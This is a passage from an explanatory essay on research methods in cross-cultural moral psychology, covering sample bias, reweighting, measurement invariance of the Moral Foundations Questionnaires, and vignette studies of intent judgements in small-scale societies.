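The clusters reflect differences of degree. People in an Eastern country may spare the young less often than people in a Southern one and still spare them more often than the old. The researchers also rescaled the nine preferences before clustering, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one. And a clustering program will divide countries into groups even if they differ only gradually.

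Some national preferences varied with social conditions. Visitors from individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with more economic inequality favoured people of high status more. Galton's problem applies to these correlations because people in neighbouring countries tend to answer alike, as the clusters show.

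#### Who the volunteers were

About 490,000 visitors, roughly a fifth of the total, filled in an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample selected itself and may not match any country's population. They think it probably resembles internet users who are interested in driverless cars. The 130 countries each supplied between 101 and 448,125 respondents. The worldwide averages give most weight to the countries where the site was popular, so they do not describe the average person or the average society.

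In the smallest countries, chance is a problem as well as self-selection. If 101 people each play one session, together they answer about 200 dilemmas about age. The margin of error for the age preference is then roughly ±0.12, large enough to make a country's exact rank unreliable.

The researchers found that visitors' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had little effect on their choices. Each shifted preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Women were about 0.06 more inclined than men to spare female characters. If men made up three quarters of the sample, correcting their share to half would raise the average preference for sparing women by only about 0.015. The researchers also reported a poststratification analysis, which reweights a sample to match the population, and considered its results reassuring.

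The country clusters broadly matched an existing map of cultural values from earlier surveys, and they reappeared when the analysis included only visitors who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Countries culturally closer to the United States, by the distance measure of Muthukrishna and colleagues, also had preferences in the game that were more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

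These checks are good evidence that the differences between countries are not just noise, but weaker evidence about what most people in a country would choose, because the checks all use people who visited the website. A 60-year-old without a degree who plays an online game about self-driving cars may not judge like other 60-year-olds without degrees.

The three strongest preferences are the least vulnerable to this criticism. Suppose that people like the volunteers make up a fifth of some country and spare the young three times in four. The country as a whole would still lean towards sparing the young unless the other four fifths did so less than about 44% of the time. The Moral Machine data don't rule out such a big difference between the two groups. The weaker preferences and the exact order of countries are much less secure. The broad regional differences are probably real, and the study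 may even understate them if educated internet users around the world are more alike than their compatriots are.

### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The large online trolley study mentioned earlier ran on the same website, in a "Classic" mode with three versions of the problem. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway car from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the car. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who responded to all three versions, from countries with at least 200 such respondents.

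On average across countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but respondents' overall willingness and the size of the drop from Loop to Footbridge varied between countries.

About 20,000 participants answered an optional survey about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education, and more than a third fit all three descriptions. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Approval levels are therefore a poor guide to national opinion, and Awad and colleagues note that the high figure for Footbridge may be partly due to who took part.

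The order of the three cases is more trustworthy than the level of support for each. Everybody answered all three, so if the volunteers were more willing than their compatriots to sacrifice people, all three figures would be too high but the order would stay the same. Self-selection could create a false order only if it affected some cases more than others. A separate survey with large random samples in the United States, China and Russia also found more support for acting in Switch than in Loop. Still, 24 of the 42 countries are in Europe and none is in Africa. Almost all participants must have had schooling and internet access, so the results cannot show whether the order also holds in small-scale societies, where researchers have to present the dilemmas in person.

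The study also shows the risk of comparing only two countries. Earlier research had often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Easterners were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The new data showed the same difference, but the United States was among the most willing of the Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing of the Asian ones. The earlier comparisons had probably exaggerated the gap between East and West.

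One possible explanation for the differences between countries is relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who endorse the sacrifice tend to seem less trustworthy, and losing a friend matters more where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the case. But the pattern came mostly from a few Asian countries. The best-known relational mobility scores also came from volunteers whom researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements by offering feedback on their relationships.

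### Does the site matter?

Some evidence suggests that psychologists worry too much about where their participants live. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each study ran in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated in the original direction, and the typical effect was much smaller than first reported.

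Differences between the new participants and the original ones do not seem to be the usual reason replications fail, though psychologists often give that explanation. If they were, effects should have appeared at some sites and vanished at others, which mostly did not happen when Klein and colleagues tested 28 effects across sites. A statistical test detected variation between sites for 11 of the effects, but the variation was usually small, and only one effect varied even moderately. Klein and colleagues concluded that the results depended more on which effect they were testing than on where they tested it. According to *Kinds of Replication*, a wider analysis of 68 effects from similar projects found little or no variation between sites in most cases.

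They also compared WEIRD and less WEIRD countries in an exploratory analysis and found that only three of the 28 effects depended on how WEIRD a country was. About 50 of the 403 papers that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reviewed cited the project in connection with culture.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who include the three psychologists who coined "WEIRD", reply that the project had too little cultural variety to support such a conclusion. Thirty-nine percent of the participants were in the United States. The sites were universities and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The average participant's country was only 0.062 from the United States on the scale of cultural distance, closer than Germany (0.069). The most distant countries are at about 0.3.

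Suppose an effect is strongest in the United States, shrinks steadily with cultural distance and disappears at a distance of 0.3. At a distance of 0.062, it would still have about four fifths of its American strength. A project with such samples could easily miss the decline.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated studies with the same mix of countries as Many Labs 2 and an effect of typical size. The project's test for WEIRDness detected a difference only 28% of the time when the effect was absent in the most distant countries, and 4% of the time when it was half as large there.

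The method of classifying countries made matters worse. Klein and colleagues, like some other researchers, scored countries on each letter of the acronym. They then split the countries at the mean score, which put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden but in a different group from Uruguay. The American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, counted as a site in a country that was not rich.

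Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data using cultural distance instead of these two groups. The estimated influence of culture rose slightly, but the conclusions hardly changed. The original claim remains in doubt because a better measure of culture cannot make up for the people missing from the samples, but the critics have not shown that culture changes these effects either.

The main finding of Many Labs 2 is still useful. Gervais, one of the critics, had already accepted in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* that the project was a good test of variation between volunteer sites, at least for the effects it included. A researcher whose finding fails to replicate at a similar university should not assume that the students there were different. It is much riskier to infer that an effect found at 60 universities would also appear in a village.

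Research on generosity shows that this inference can fail. People in many countries and laboratories give up more for those close to them than for strangers or distant acquaintances. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) adapted the usual experiment for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where many people cannot read. Social closeness had no independent effect on generosity in those communities, though it had one among the Americans in the same study. Their checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully explain the result.

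### When a narrow sample is enough

A claim that something can happen doesn't need a diverse sample, because a few clear cases from any population can show it. For example, some American students refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game, which is enough to refute the theory that people always maximize their own earnings.

Sometimes the target population is narrow. Bulbulia gives the example of research on elderly care, which should not recruit young children. Similarly, a study of how American jurors judge negligence needs a good sample of American adults, and adding villagers from Bolivia would not improve the study.

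Experiments can also generalize better than opinion polls. Suppose researchers tell a random half of their participants that a harm was accidental, and this raises forgiveness by 30 percentage points among graduates and non-graduates alike. The effect is then 30 points whatever the share of graduates in the sample, even if the two groups differ greatly in how forgiving they are to begin with. Awad therefore accepts Western convenience samples when an effect varies little between cultures, but finding that out usually requires a study in several cultures.

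### Reweighting the sample

When researchers know that their sample is unbalanced, they can sometimes correct it. *Poststratification* means reweighting a sample's answers so that its groups have the shares they have in the target population. Suppose 80% of graduates and 40% of other people approve of some act. In a sample with 75% graduates, overall approval is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

If only 15% of the population are graduates, the correct figure is

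0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 40% = 46%.

A large majority of the raw sample approves, but most of the population does not, even though everyone in the sample understood the question and answered honestly.

The same correction can be made by weighting each participant. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2, and each non-graduate gets 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4. Weighting makes the result less precise because it now depends mostly on the non-graduates, who make up only 250 of 1,000 participants. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for a random sample of the same size.

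Poststratification requires three assumptions, which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out in *A causal inference framework for poststratification*. Within each group, whether someone takes part must be unrelated to their answer. Every group must have at least one person in the sample. And taking part must not change the answer, as it might if people became stricter about honesty because they knew a researcher was coming to ask about it.

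The first assumption is the hardest to defend. In the example, the non-graduates in the sample might all be internet users. Suppose that half of all non-graduates are online, and that 40% of these approve, compared with 20% of the others. Approval among all non-graduates is then 30%, and approval in the whole population is 37.5%. Weighting by education would still give 46%, and researchers could not detect the error from the sample alone.

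Oh and colleagues show how much error can remain after weighting. In a Korean health study of adults aged 40 to 69, 25.7% of participants smoked. Weighting by age and sex raised this to 26.5%, but a national probability survey, which gives a better estimate, found 29.7%. Weighting therefore removed only about a fifth of the gap. The participants probably differed from other Koreans in ways that age and sex do not capture, such as income.

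Adding more variables may help, but only if they affect both who takes part and how people answer. Each addition divides the sample further. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education and ten regions make 480 groups, so a sample of 1,000 people averages about two per group and will leave some groups empty. A common solution is multilevel regression and poststratification, which uses a statistical model to estimate each group's answer partly from similar groups and then weights these estimates by each group's size in the census. If the sample has no old women without schooling from one region, the model can estimate their answer from those of other old women, other people without schooling and other people from that region.

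No model can do this reliably for a kind of person who is missing altogether. Suppose the sample had contained only graduates. Approval in the sample would be 80%, and approval in the population would be

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × *x*,

where *x* is approval among non-graduates. Since *x* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the population figure could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. Giving the graduates different weights would not narrow this range, and recruiting a million more of them would not help either. A researcher can fill the gap by assuming that non-graduates resemble graduates, but this is often the very thing the study should test. A much smaller sample of non-graduates would be worth more.

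### Mapping where populations differ

Whether reweighting is appropriate depends on why two populations give different answers. In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) recommend drawing a causal diagram before comparing the populations. The diagram has arrows from causes to effects, and the researcher marks on it where the populations differ. In the example above, an arrow would run from education to approval.

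Suppose the only mark is on education, because one population has more graduates than the other. People with the same education then judge alike in both populations, so a researcher can carry results from one to the other. With the approval rates above, a second country where half the adults are graduates should have an approval rate of 60%, and the 14-point gap between the two countries would come entirely from the difference in education.

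A mark on approval itself means that people with the same education judge differently in the two countries. If 60% of graduates and 20% of others approve in the second country, its true figure is 40%, not the projected 60%. Reweighting the first country's data cannot correct this, because the approval rates within each education group differ between the countries. Cross-cultural researchers usually want to find out whether such a difference exists, so they cannot assume that it doesn't and have to collect data in both countries.

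The choice of weights also depends on the question. Researchers should weight each sample to match that country's population if they want to know how many people in each country approve. They should weight both samples to the same mix of graduates and non-graduates if they want to know whether people with similar schooling judge alike. The second comparison removes any difference that schooling produces, so it would be the wrong choice for measuring the full effect of living in one country rather than the other.

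Deffner and colleagues use the same diagrams to represent differences in measurement. People in one society might take a question about "respect" to mean obedience to elders, while people in another take it to mean politeness to strangers, even if the two populations have the same values. With perfect samples and correct weights, researchers would still be comparing answers to two different questions.

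## Checking that moral questions mean the same thing everywhere

Suppose adults in two countries rate how strongly they agree that obedience to parents is an important virtue, and their averages on a five-point scale are 3.1 and 3.6. The gap could reflect a difference in values, but it could also come from the translation, from habits of answering questionnaires, or from what people in each country take "obedience" to involve.

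The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a good example of how researchers deal with this problem. They tested it in many countries, found serious faults and rewrote it. It is based on moral foundations theory, according to which people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition and each culture builds its own moral code on them. The original theory has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first version of the questionnaire has 30 items. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration such as unequal treatment is when they decide whether an act is right or wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements.

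### What can differ besides morality

A translation can be accurate word for word and still change the question. One statement in the first questionnaire is "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural." Atari, Haidt and colleagues report in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) that researchers who used the questionnaire in Iran had difficulty translating this statement. The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which one translator puts the items into the new language, a second translates them back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches plain mistakes but can miss a word that translates back as "unnatural" even though it mainly describes artificial food in the other language.

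People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Some tend to agree with any statement, and others avoid strong answers. Suppose 30% of people in a country always choose the midpoint, 3, while the rest average 4.5. The country's average is then 4.05, even if everyone there holds the view equally strongly.

Another problem is that people compare themselves with different groups. A woman who prays once a day may call herself very religious in a secular city and only moderately religious in a devout village. If everyone uses their neighbours as the standard, two countries with very different levels of devotion could end up with the same average. This problem affects questions about particular acts, such as how often someone prayed last week, less than questions about what kind of person someone is.

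Societies disagree about which matters are moral. Shweder and colleagues found that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules of purity. An American researcher listing possible wrongs would probably not think to include a haircut. Participants may also rate an item on the researcher's list even though they have no moral opinion about it.

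Similar misunderstandings affect tasks without questionnaires. In *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research*, Wen, Amir and colleagues (2025) describe a test of whether young children recognize themselves in a mirror. An experimenter secretly marks the child's face or body, and the child passes by trying to remove the mark after seeing the reflection. Most of the Kenyan children tested froze instead. Local adults explained that the children knew the experimenter had put the mark there and did not want to disobey an authority. In rural Bangladesh, an imported task for measuring how generosity changes with social distance failed because people there thought about closeness in ways the task did not capture. Researchers who tell villagers short stories about wrongdoing face similar doubts about what their listeners understood.

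### Measurement invariance

Psychologists describe the link between a person's values and their answer to an item with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as respect for authority. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects one person's answer to one item. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group.

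In the example of obedience to parents, suppose that the average trait level is 2 in both countries and the loading is 0.8 in both. The intercept is 1.5 in the first country and 2.0 in the second, perhaps because the second translation uses a milder word for "obedience". Errors average out to zero, so the expected averages are

1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 and 2.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

People in the two countries respect authority equally, but their answers differ by half a point.

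If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the same rise in respect for authority would change the answers twice as much in the first country. A researcher might then conclude that religion has a stronger influence on respect for authority in that country, when the item is only more sensitive there.

Researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they use several items to measure it and examine which answers rise and fall together. Invariance has three main levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before it.

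| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | The general structure of people's answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as age or religiosity |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

To test these levels, researchers first let each group have its own loadings and intercepts. They then make the loadings equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which compares the model with one that treats all the items as unrelated. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) treat a fall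 of 0.01 or more in this index between levels as a sign that invariance has failed.

Methodologists disagree about how strict to be. According to Wild and colleagues, some require scalar invariance for comparing average trait levels, and equal error variances as well for comparing raw scores. Others think these standards exclude meaningful findings, and that configural or metric invariance is often enough.

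The size of the failure should matter in this dispute. If one of six items has an intercept half a point too high, their average will be only about 0.08 points too high. That is enough to reverse the order of two countries with similar scores, but it cannot explain a gap of a whole point. A failed test is therefore a reason to find out which items caused it and how far off they are, and the comparison may still be valid.

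### Problems with the first questionnaire

In an early test of invariance, researchers gave a 20-item short form to students in 27 countries, but the five-foundation model did not converge properly, according to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. The researchers had divided the countries into three sets of nine, and in every country in the first set, the model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. Correlations cannot exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that the data do not separate the traits the model assumes. The first set included the United States and Germany as well as India and Kenya, so the problem was not confined to non-Western countries.

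The researchers then rebuilt the model from the first set's answers. Only ten of the 20 items went mainly with the foundation they were meant to measure. The rebuilt model ran in six countries from the second set and two from the third. In the six from the second set, the fit index was 0.870 at the configural level, 0.819 at the metric level and 0.621 at the scalar level. It was already too low at the configural level, and it then fell by far more than the usual limit.

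The short form, a fixed order of items and fairly small samples may have contributed to the failure. But other questionnaires did better with participants from the same project, including a survey of general beliefs about how the world works, which an international team had developed from the start.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a more favourable conclusion with data from 30 societies. They found the same five foundations in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, but the loadings differed. The short form therefore passed the configural test but failed the metric one, so the result does not justify comparing averages or correlations. Atari and colleagues also object to sorting the societies into these two groups. That grouping may be one reason the results look better than those from 27 separate countries.

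The comparison between Iran and the United States failed at all three levels. Among Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, while all five foundations were closely linked among Iranians. Researchers in Britain and in the Pakistani province of Punjab also had trouble recovering the five foundations. Even within the United States, Davis and colleagues found equal loadings but unequal intercepts when they compared Black and White students, so a difference between the two groups' average scores might not reflect a difference in values.

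### Building the second version

Atari and colleagues started again with new items and participants from several cultures. They split fairness into two foundations, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute). They dropped the questions about relevance, which had made the scales less consistent, and an item about whether God would approve, which had partly measured religion instead of purity. People now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions.

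The researchers wrote 116 items and reduced them in stages. They first tried the items on 840 people in the United States and India, then tested 90 of them on 971 people in those countries and Iran. The Iranian sample had only 100 people, because economic sanctions prevented the researchers from paying participants. Next, 1,549 people answered 71 items in the United States, Ecuador and China, which the researchers chose for their cultural distance from one another. In the main study, the researchers gave the remaining 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each. The final version has 36 items, six for each foundation. A last study added Canada, bringing the total to 25 populations.

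In the main study, the same six foundations appeared in all 19 countries. The researchers report strong support for this shared structure, known as configural invariance, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. The comparative fit index for the model across countries was 0.896, below the usual cutoff of 0.95, though two other measures of fit were satisfactory.

For the loadings and intercepts, they used a newer and more lenient method called alignment. It does not require exact equality. Instead, it looks for a solution in which most values are nearly the same across countries and a few are very different, and researchers accept the scale if no more than 25% differ. Almost all the loadings passed. With six items in 19 countries, each foundation has 114 intercepts:

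| Foundation | Subjects of the items | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for people who suffer | 6 (5.3%) |
| Equality | Equal incomes and resources | 25 (21.9%) |
| Proportionality | Rewards for effort and merit | 13 (11.4%) |
| Loyalty | Country, community and team | 28 (24.6%) |
| Authority | Parents, elders, leaders and tradition | 19 (16.7%) |
| Purity | Chastity, the body, foul language and natural medicine | 45 (39.5%) |

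Loyalty passed, but one more differing intercept would have put it over the limit. Purity clearly failed. All six of its intercepts were unusual in Argentina, and an item about treating the body as a temple worked differently in more countries than any other item.

This matters because purity also showed the largest cultural difference. People in countries culturally farther from the United States scored higher on all six foundations, but the correlation was 0.43 for purity and no more than 0.25 for any other. Some contrasts are too large to dismiss, such as Egypt's average purity score of 4.19 and Ireland's 2.51. The intercepts would have to differ by 1.68 points on average to explain that whole gap. The difference between Argentina's 2.60 and New Zealand's 2.58 is too small to interpret.

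The purity items also have little in common. In the pooled data, where loadings run roughly from 0 to 1, the items on chastity and on virginity before marriage loaded at 0.84 and 0.79, while those on natural medicine, foul language and the body as a temple loaded between 0.21 and 0.29. The items therefore mostly share an attitude to sex, but a reader who sees that Egyptians score higher on "purity" could easily imagine something broader.

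The relationships between foundations are more secure, because they do not depend on equal intercepts. The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged only 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Caring about equal incomes is therefore a poor predictor of wanting to reward hard work, which supports splitting fairness in two. Researchers had found that the foundations formed two clusters among Americans, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six formed a single cluster.

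A further study of 1,410 people compared the two versions of the questionnaire. On average, the new version explained 37% of the variation in related measures such as empathy and religiosity, and the old one explained 30%. Four fifths of the participants lived in the United States, so the study cannot show that the new version predicts as well elsewhere.

Everyone in the main study could read and complete an online survey, and nobody came from a small-scale society. The Kenyan, Nigerian and South African participants answered in English. The study is therefore good evidence that the questionnaire works better than its predecessor among people used to such surveys, but it provides no evidence about other people.

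### Later tests of the second version

Researchers in Turkey also found six foundations. Researchers who tested these in the United States and Britain found support for them too, but found that group loyalty and national loyalty were separate. The original data already suggested this split, since the three loyalty items that mention a country had loadings of at least 0.70 and the three about teams and communities had loadings below 0.40.

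Wild and colleagues reanalysed questionnaire answers that 1,049 trainee teachers at a Ghanaian university had given in English. The model with six foundations fitted well, with an index of 0.980. A model with only one trait, a general tendency to endorse moral statements, fitted clearly worse, but its index of 0.956 was still just above the usual standard. A high fit index therefore does not show that people distinguish the six foundations sharply.

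The Ghanaian data also give little support to the theory's broader division between concerns for individuals (care and equality) and concerns that bind groups together (the other four). The two broader traits correlated at 0.97, so they were almost impossible to tell apart. This agrees with the single cluster found in most of the 19 countries, which came from different participants.

Men's and women's answers in Ghana passed every level of invariance testing. The researchers did not test invariance between Ghana and another country, so the result cannot support a claim that Ghanaians value authority more than New Zealanders do. The result also comes from young, educated people at one university.

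Purity was again a problem because its reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer the items for one trait, was 0.58, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. *The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) reports purity reliabilities from 0.65 in Japan and Saudi Arabia to 0.80 in New Zealand, with seven of 20 countries below 0.70. These figures seem to come from the main study's own participants plus a sample of 449 Americans, so they are not independent confirmation. Atari and colleagues had used a different formula, which put every country above 0.70. Uneven reliability can create false differences between countries, because a noisier scale correlates less strongly with other measures. Purity might seem less connected to religion in Japan than in New Zealand only because the scale is less reliable in Japan.

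In March 2026, Musa, Müller and Hopp published *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, a plan to test a German version of the questionnaire, including its invariance, with about 1,200 people.

### What the questions leave out

An invariance test covers only the items in the questionnaire. If researchers didn't think to ask about a value, respondents have no way to express it, even if people everywhere interpret the items the same way.

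Qeirat, the Iranian ideal of guarding one's family and country, is the clearest example. After the first questionnaire performed poorly in Iran, Atari, Graham and Dehghani built a second model, starting with Iranian values instead of the theory's list, and found qeirat. An Iranian man who believes that protecting his sister is his first duty might score high on loyalty or authority, but so might someone who cares mainly about the army, and the scores would not distinguish them.

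The second questionnaire does not measure qeirat either, even though some Iranians helped test its items. Atari and colleagues list honor, liberty and ownership among several possible further foundations for which no questionnaire yet works well across cultures.

The search for invariance can make such omissions more likely. When the researchers chose items for equality, they dropped two because they had loading problems in at least one country. That is sensible if the aim is to compare countries. But items about a value that is central in one society and makes little sense in another will tend to have the same problems. The procedure will remove them and keep the items that people in all the test countries understand in roughly the same way.

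*WEIRD Questions* treats the choice of topics as a source of bias separate from who takes part and who does the research. Psychologists have studied only a small part of what people think, feel and do, so asking more people the same questions will not fill the gap. The proposed remedies include giving more credit to descriptive research and changing the discipline's incentives.

A questionnaire with an incomplete list of moral values can still support limited comparisons. For example, it can leave out qeirat and still compare how much Egyptians and the Irish value loyalty to their country. The incompleteness is a much bigger problem for claims about morality as a whole. Finding that 36 items written to measure six foundations fall into six groups does not establish that morality has six foundations. Curry and colleagues, who started from a different theory, list seven kinds of moral value,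 including bravery and property, and leave out purity.

A study can reduce the problem by comparing societies on a common set of items and adding local items for each one. Wen and colleagues recommend observation and ethnography for learning what a task or concept means to the people involved. Interviews before the survey about what makes someone a good or bad person would also be an inexpensive way to find values it would otherwise miss. Researchers should report the local items separately, since they may mean little in other societies.

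### Biases the tests cannot detect

Invariance tests are good at finding a single bad item, because its answers stand out from the rest. They can miss a bias that affects all the items together. Suppose that every item has an intercept of 1.5 and a loading of 0.8, and that people in two countries have the same trait level, 2. In the second country, politeness leads people to add 0.4 to every answer, so their average is 3.5 instead of 3.1. The statistical model can explain this perfectly well without unequal intercepts, by putting the second country's trait level at 2.5:

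1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5.

The questionnaire passes at the scalar level, and the researcher reports a difference in values that does not exist.

On the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, differences in how people use the rating scale can look like differences in values, because agreement raises the score on all 36 items. Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may be more committed to these values, but they would get much the same scores if they were just more willing to choose the top of the scale.

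A rough check is to subtract a country's average across all six foundations from its score on each one. Egypt's purity score is 1.56 points higher than Japan's, but after this subtraction the gap is only 0.11. Between Egypt and New Zealand, it falls from 1.61 to 0.65. New Zealanders seem to rank purity lower among their concerns than Egyptians do, while almost all of the gap between Egypt and Japan could come from how people use the scale. But if Egyptians do care more about all six foundations, the subtraction also removes a real difference, so it is best to report both figures. It would also help to include items on which agreement means *less* of the trait. Someone who agrees both that children should obey their parents and that they should defy them probably tends to agree with statements whatever they say.

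Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in Causal Inference Part 3*, objects more generally that statistical tests cannot establish that a measure is free of bias, even if it passes at the configural, metric and scalar levels. The trait being measured is only one cause of a recorded answer. A causal diagram can show the other causes as arrows, but the tests use only the recorded answers, so they cannot identify which causes produced them.

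One of Bulbulia's examples is a study of whether attending religious services makes people give more to charity. In some cultures people might under-report their gifts because others associate charity with gullibility, and in others they might exaggerate because employers favour charitable people. Controlling for earlier giving would not solve this, because the same habits distort the earlier reports. Attendance could also change how people report their giving. If sermons taught people to overstate their generosity without making them more generous, those who attended would report giving more in every country, and the measure could still pass all the tests.

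Invariance tests can still find mistranslated items and sets of items that do not measure a single trait. Detecting the biases Bulbulia describes requires evidence outside the questionnaire, such as donation records or direct observation, and local experts who know what people might have reason to hide. Bulbulia generally advises researchers to report each culture's results separately, without comparing them, unless they can rule out such errors in every culture. Few published comparisons of moral values would meet that standard. A more workable rule is to calculate how large a reporting bias would have to be to explain the result and ask people who know the societies whether a bias of that size is plausible.

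## Testing moral judgement in small-scale societies

Many adults in small-scale societies cannot read a questionnaire, so researchers usually read out short stories about wrongdoing, called vignettes, and ask people to judge them. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used this method to test what they call the moral intent hypothesis, the idea that people everywhere consider someone's reasons for acting and so judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than the same act done by accident. Experiments in industrialized countries had strongly supported the hypothesis, but nobody had tested it in a small-scale society outside the West.

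### Accidents and deliberate wrongs in ten societies

Barrett and colleagues chose eight small-scale societies with different ways of life. They included the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia, and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji, who fish and garden. The others were the Martu of Australia, the Shuar and Tsimane of South America, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Large societies have borrowed laws and moral ideas from one another, so contact could explain agreement between Americans and Japanese, but it is less likely to explain agreement between Americans and the Hadza. The team also worked at two Western sites, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian mountain village of Storozhnitsa. The village was useful because a difference between Los Angeles and the Hadza alone could be due to city life.

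Each of the 322 participants, about 32 per society, heard four stories, in which a man takes somebody's bag, poisons a village well, hits someone or eats a food that the society disapproves of. The researchers varied his reasons. In some versions of the bag story, for example, he took the bag deliberately or mistook it for his own. Other versions left out whether he meant to take it, but gave him a motive (the bag held jewellery) or a reason not to (it held nothing of value). Deliberateness and motive had similar effects on judgements, so the researchers combined them into a single comparison between "high intent" and "low intent".

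Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of him. Each rating used a five-point scale, for example from "very bad" to "very good". Participants also said whether the man had acted on purpose and how the act had affected the victim, which let the researchers check that participants had understood the story.

Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about 5. This does not make a harsh judgement five times as likely. Suppose that 20% of people call an accident "very bad", which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 4, or 56%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of wrong:

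| Wrong | High intent multiplies the odds by | If 20% call the low-intent version "very bad", the share for high intent is |
|---|---|---|
| All four combined | 5 | 56% |
| Theft | 20 | 83% |
| Poisoning the well | 7 | 64% |
| Eating forbidden food | 1.5 | 27% |

The effect of intent on moral judgement varied by society. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall in Yasawa or among the Himba. Storozhnitsa is a Ukrainian village, so city life is unlikely to explain the Western results. For theft and poisoning, intent mattered a great deal at the two Western sites and little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

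Societies differed most over theft and least over forbidden food. But the food story was a poor test in some places. In Los Angeles the food was dog meat, and people were roughly neutral about a man eating it, whether or not he knew what it was.

### Which excuses people accept

In a second set of stories, one man hits another for various reasons, and each participant judged three of them.

| Reason for the blow | Judgement |
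|---|---|
| The other man was attacking him | Excused almost everywhere, and praised at both Western sites |
| He had to get to a bucket to put out a fire | Excused almost everywhere, and praised in Storozhnitsa |
| He has a history of mental illness | Largely excused at the Western sites, not excused in Yasawa |
| He mistook play-fighting for a real fight | Largely excused at the Western sites, not excused in Yasawa |
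| He believes that hitting weak people to toughen them is good | Excused nowhere |

Barrett and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of the hypothesis, in which reasons matter for most moral judgements everywhere. They accept a weak version, in which reasons play some part in every society. The weak version would make judging by intention a functional universal at most.

In Yasawa, even the weak version depends on the stories about excuses, because intent made no difference in the first set of stories. Saxe (2016), in *Moral status of accidents*, argues that Yasawans do consider what a person believes. They judged the man who misread a play-fight more harshly than the man who hit someone on his way to a fire, though both meant well and both blows proved unnecessary. But an onlooker could distinguish these cases without considering anyone's beliefs, since there was a real fire but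 no real fight. An onlooker could also recognise self-defence against an attacker with a knife without considering beliefs.

The check questions give Saxe better evidence. When asked directly, Yasawans correctly distinguished accidents from deliberate acts. They understood the difference but gave it no weight, at least in the judgements they voiced. Many Pacific societies have a norm against guessing at other people's thoughts, so what Yasawans tell an interviewer may differ from what they privately think.

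### Sperber's objection

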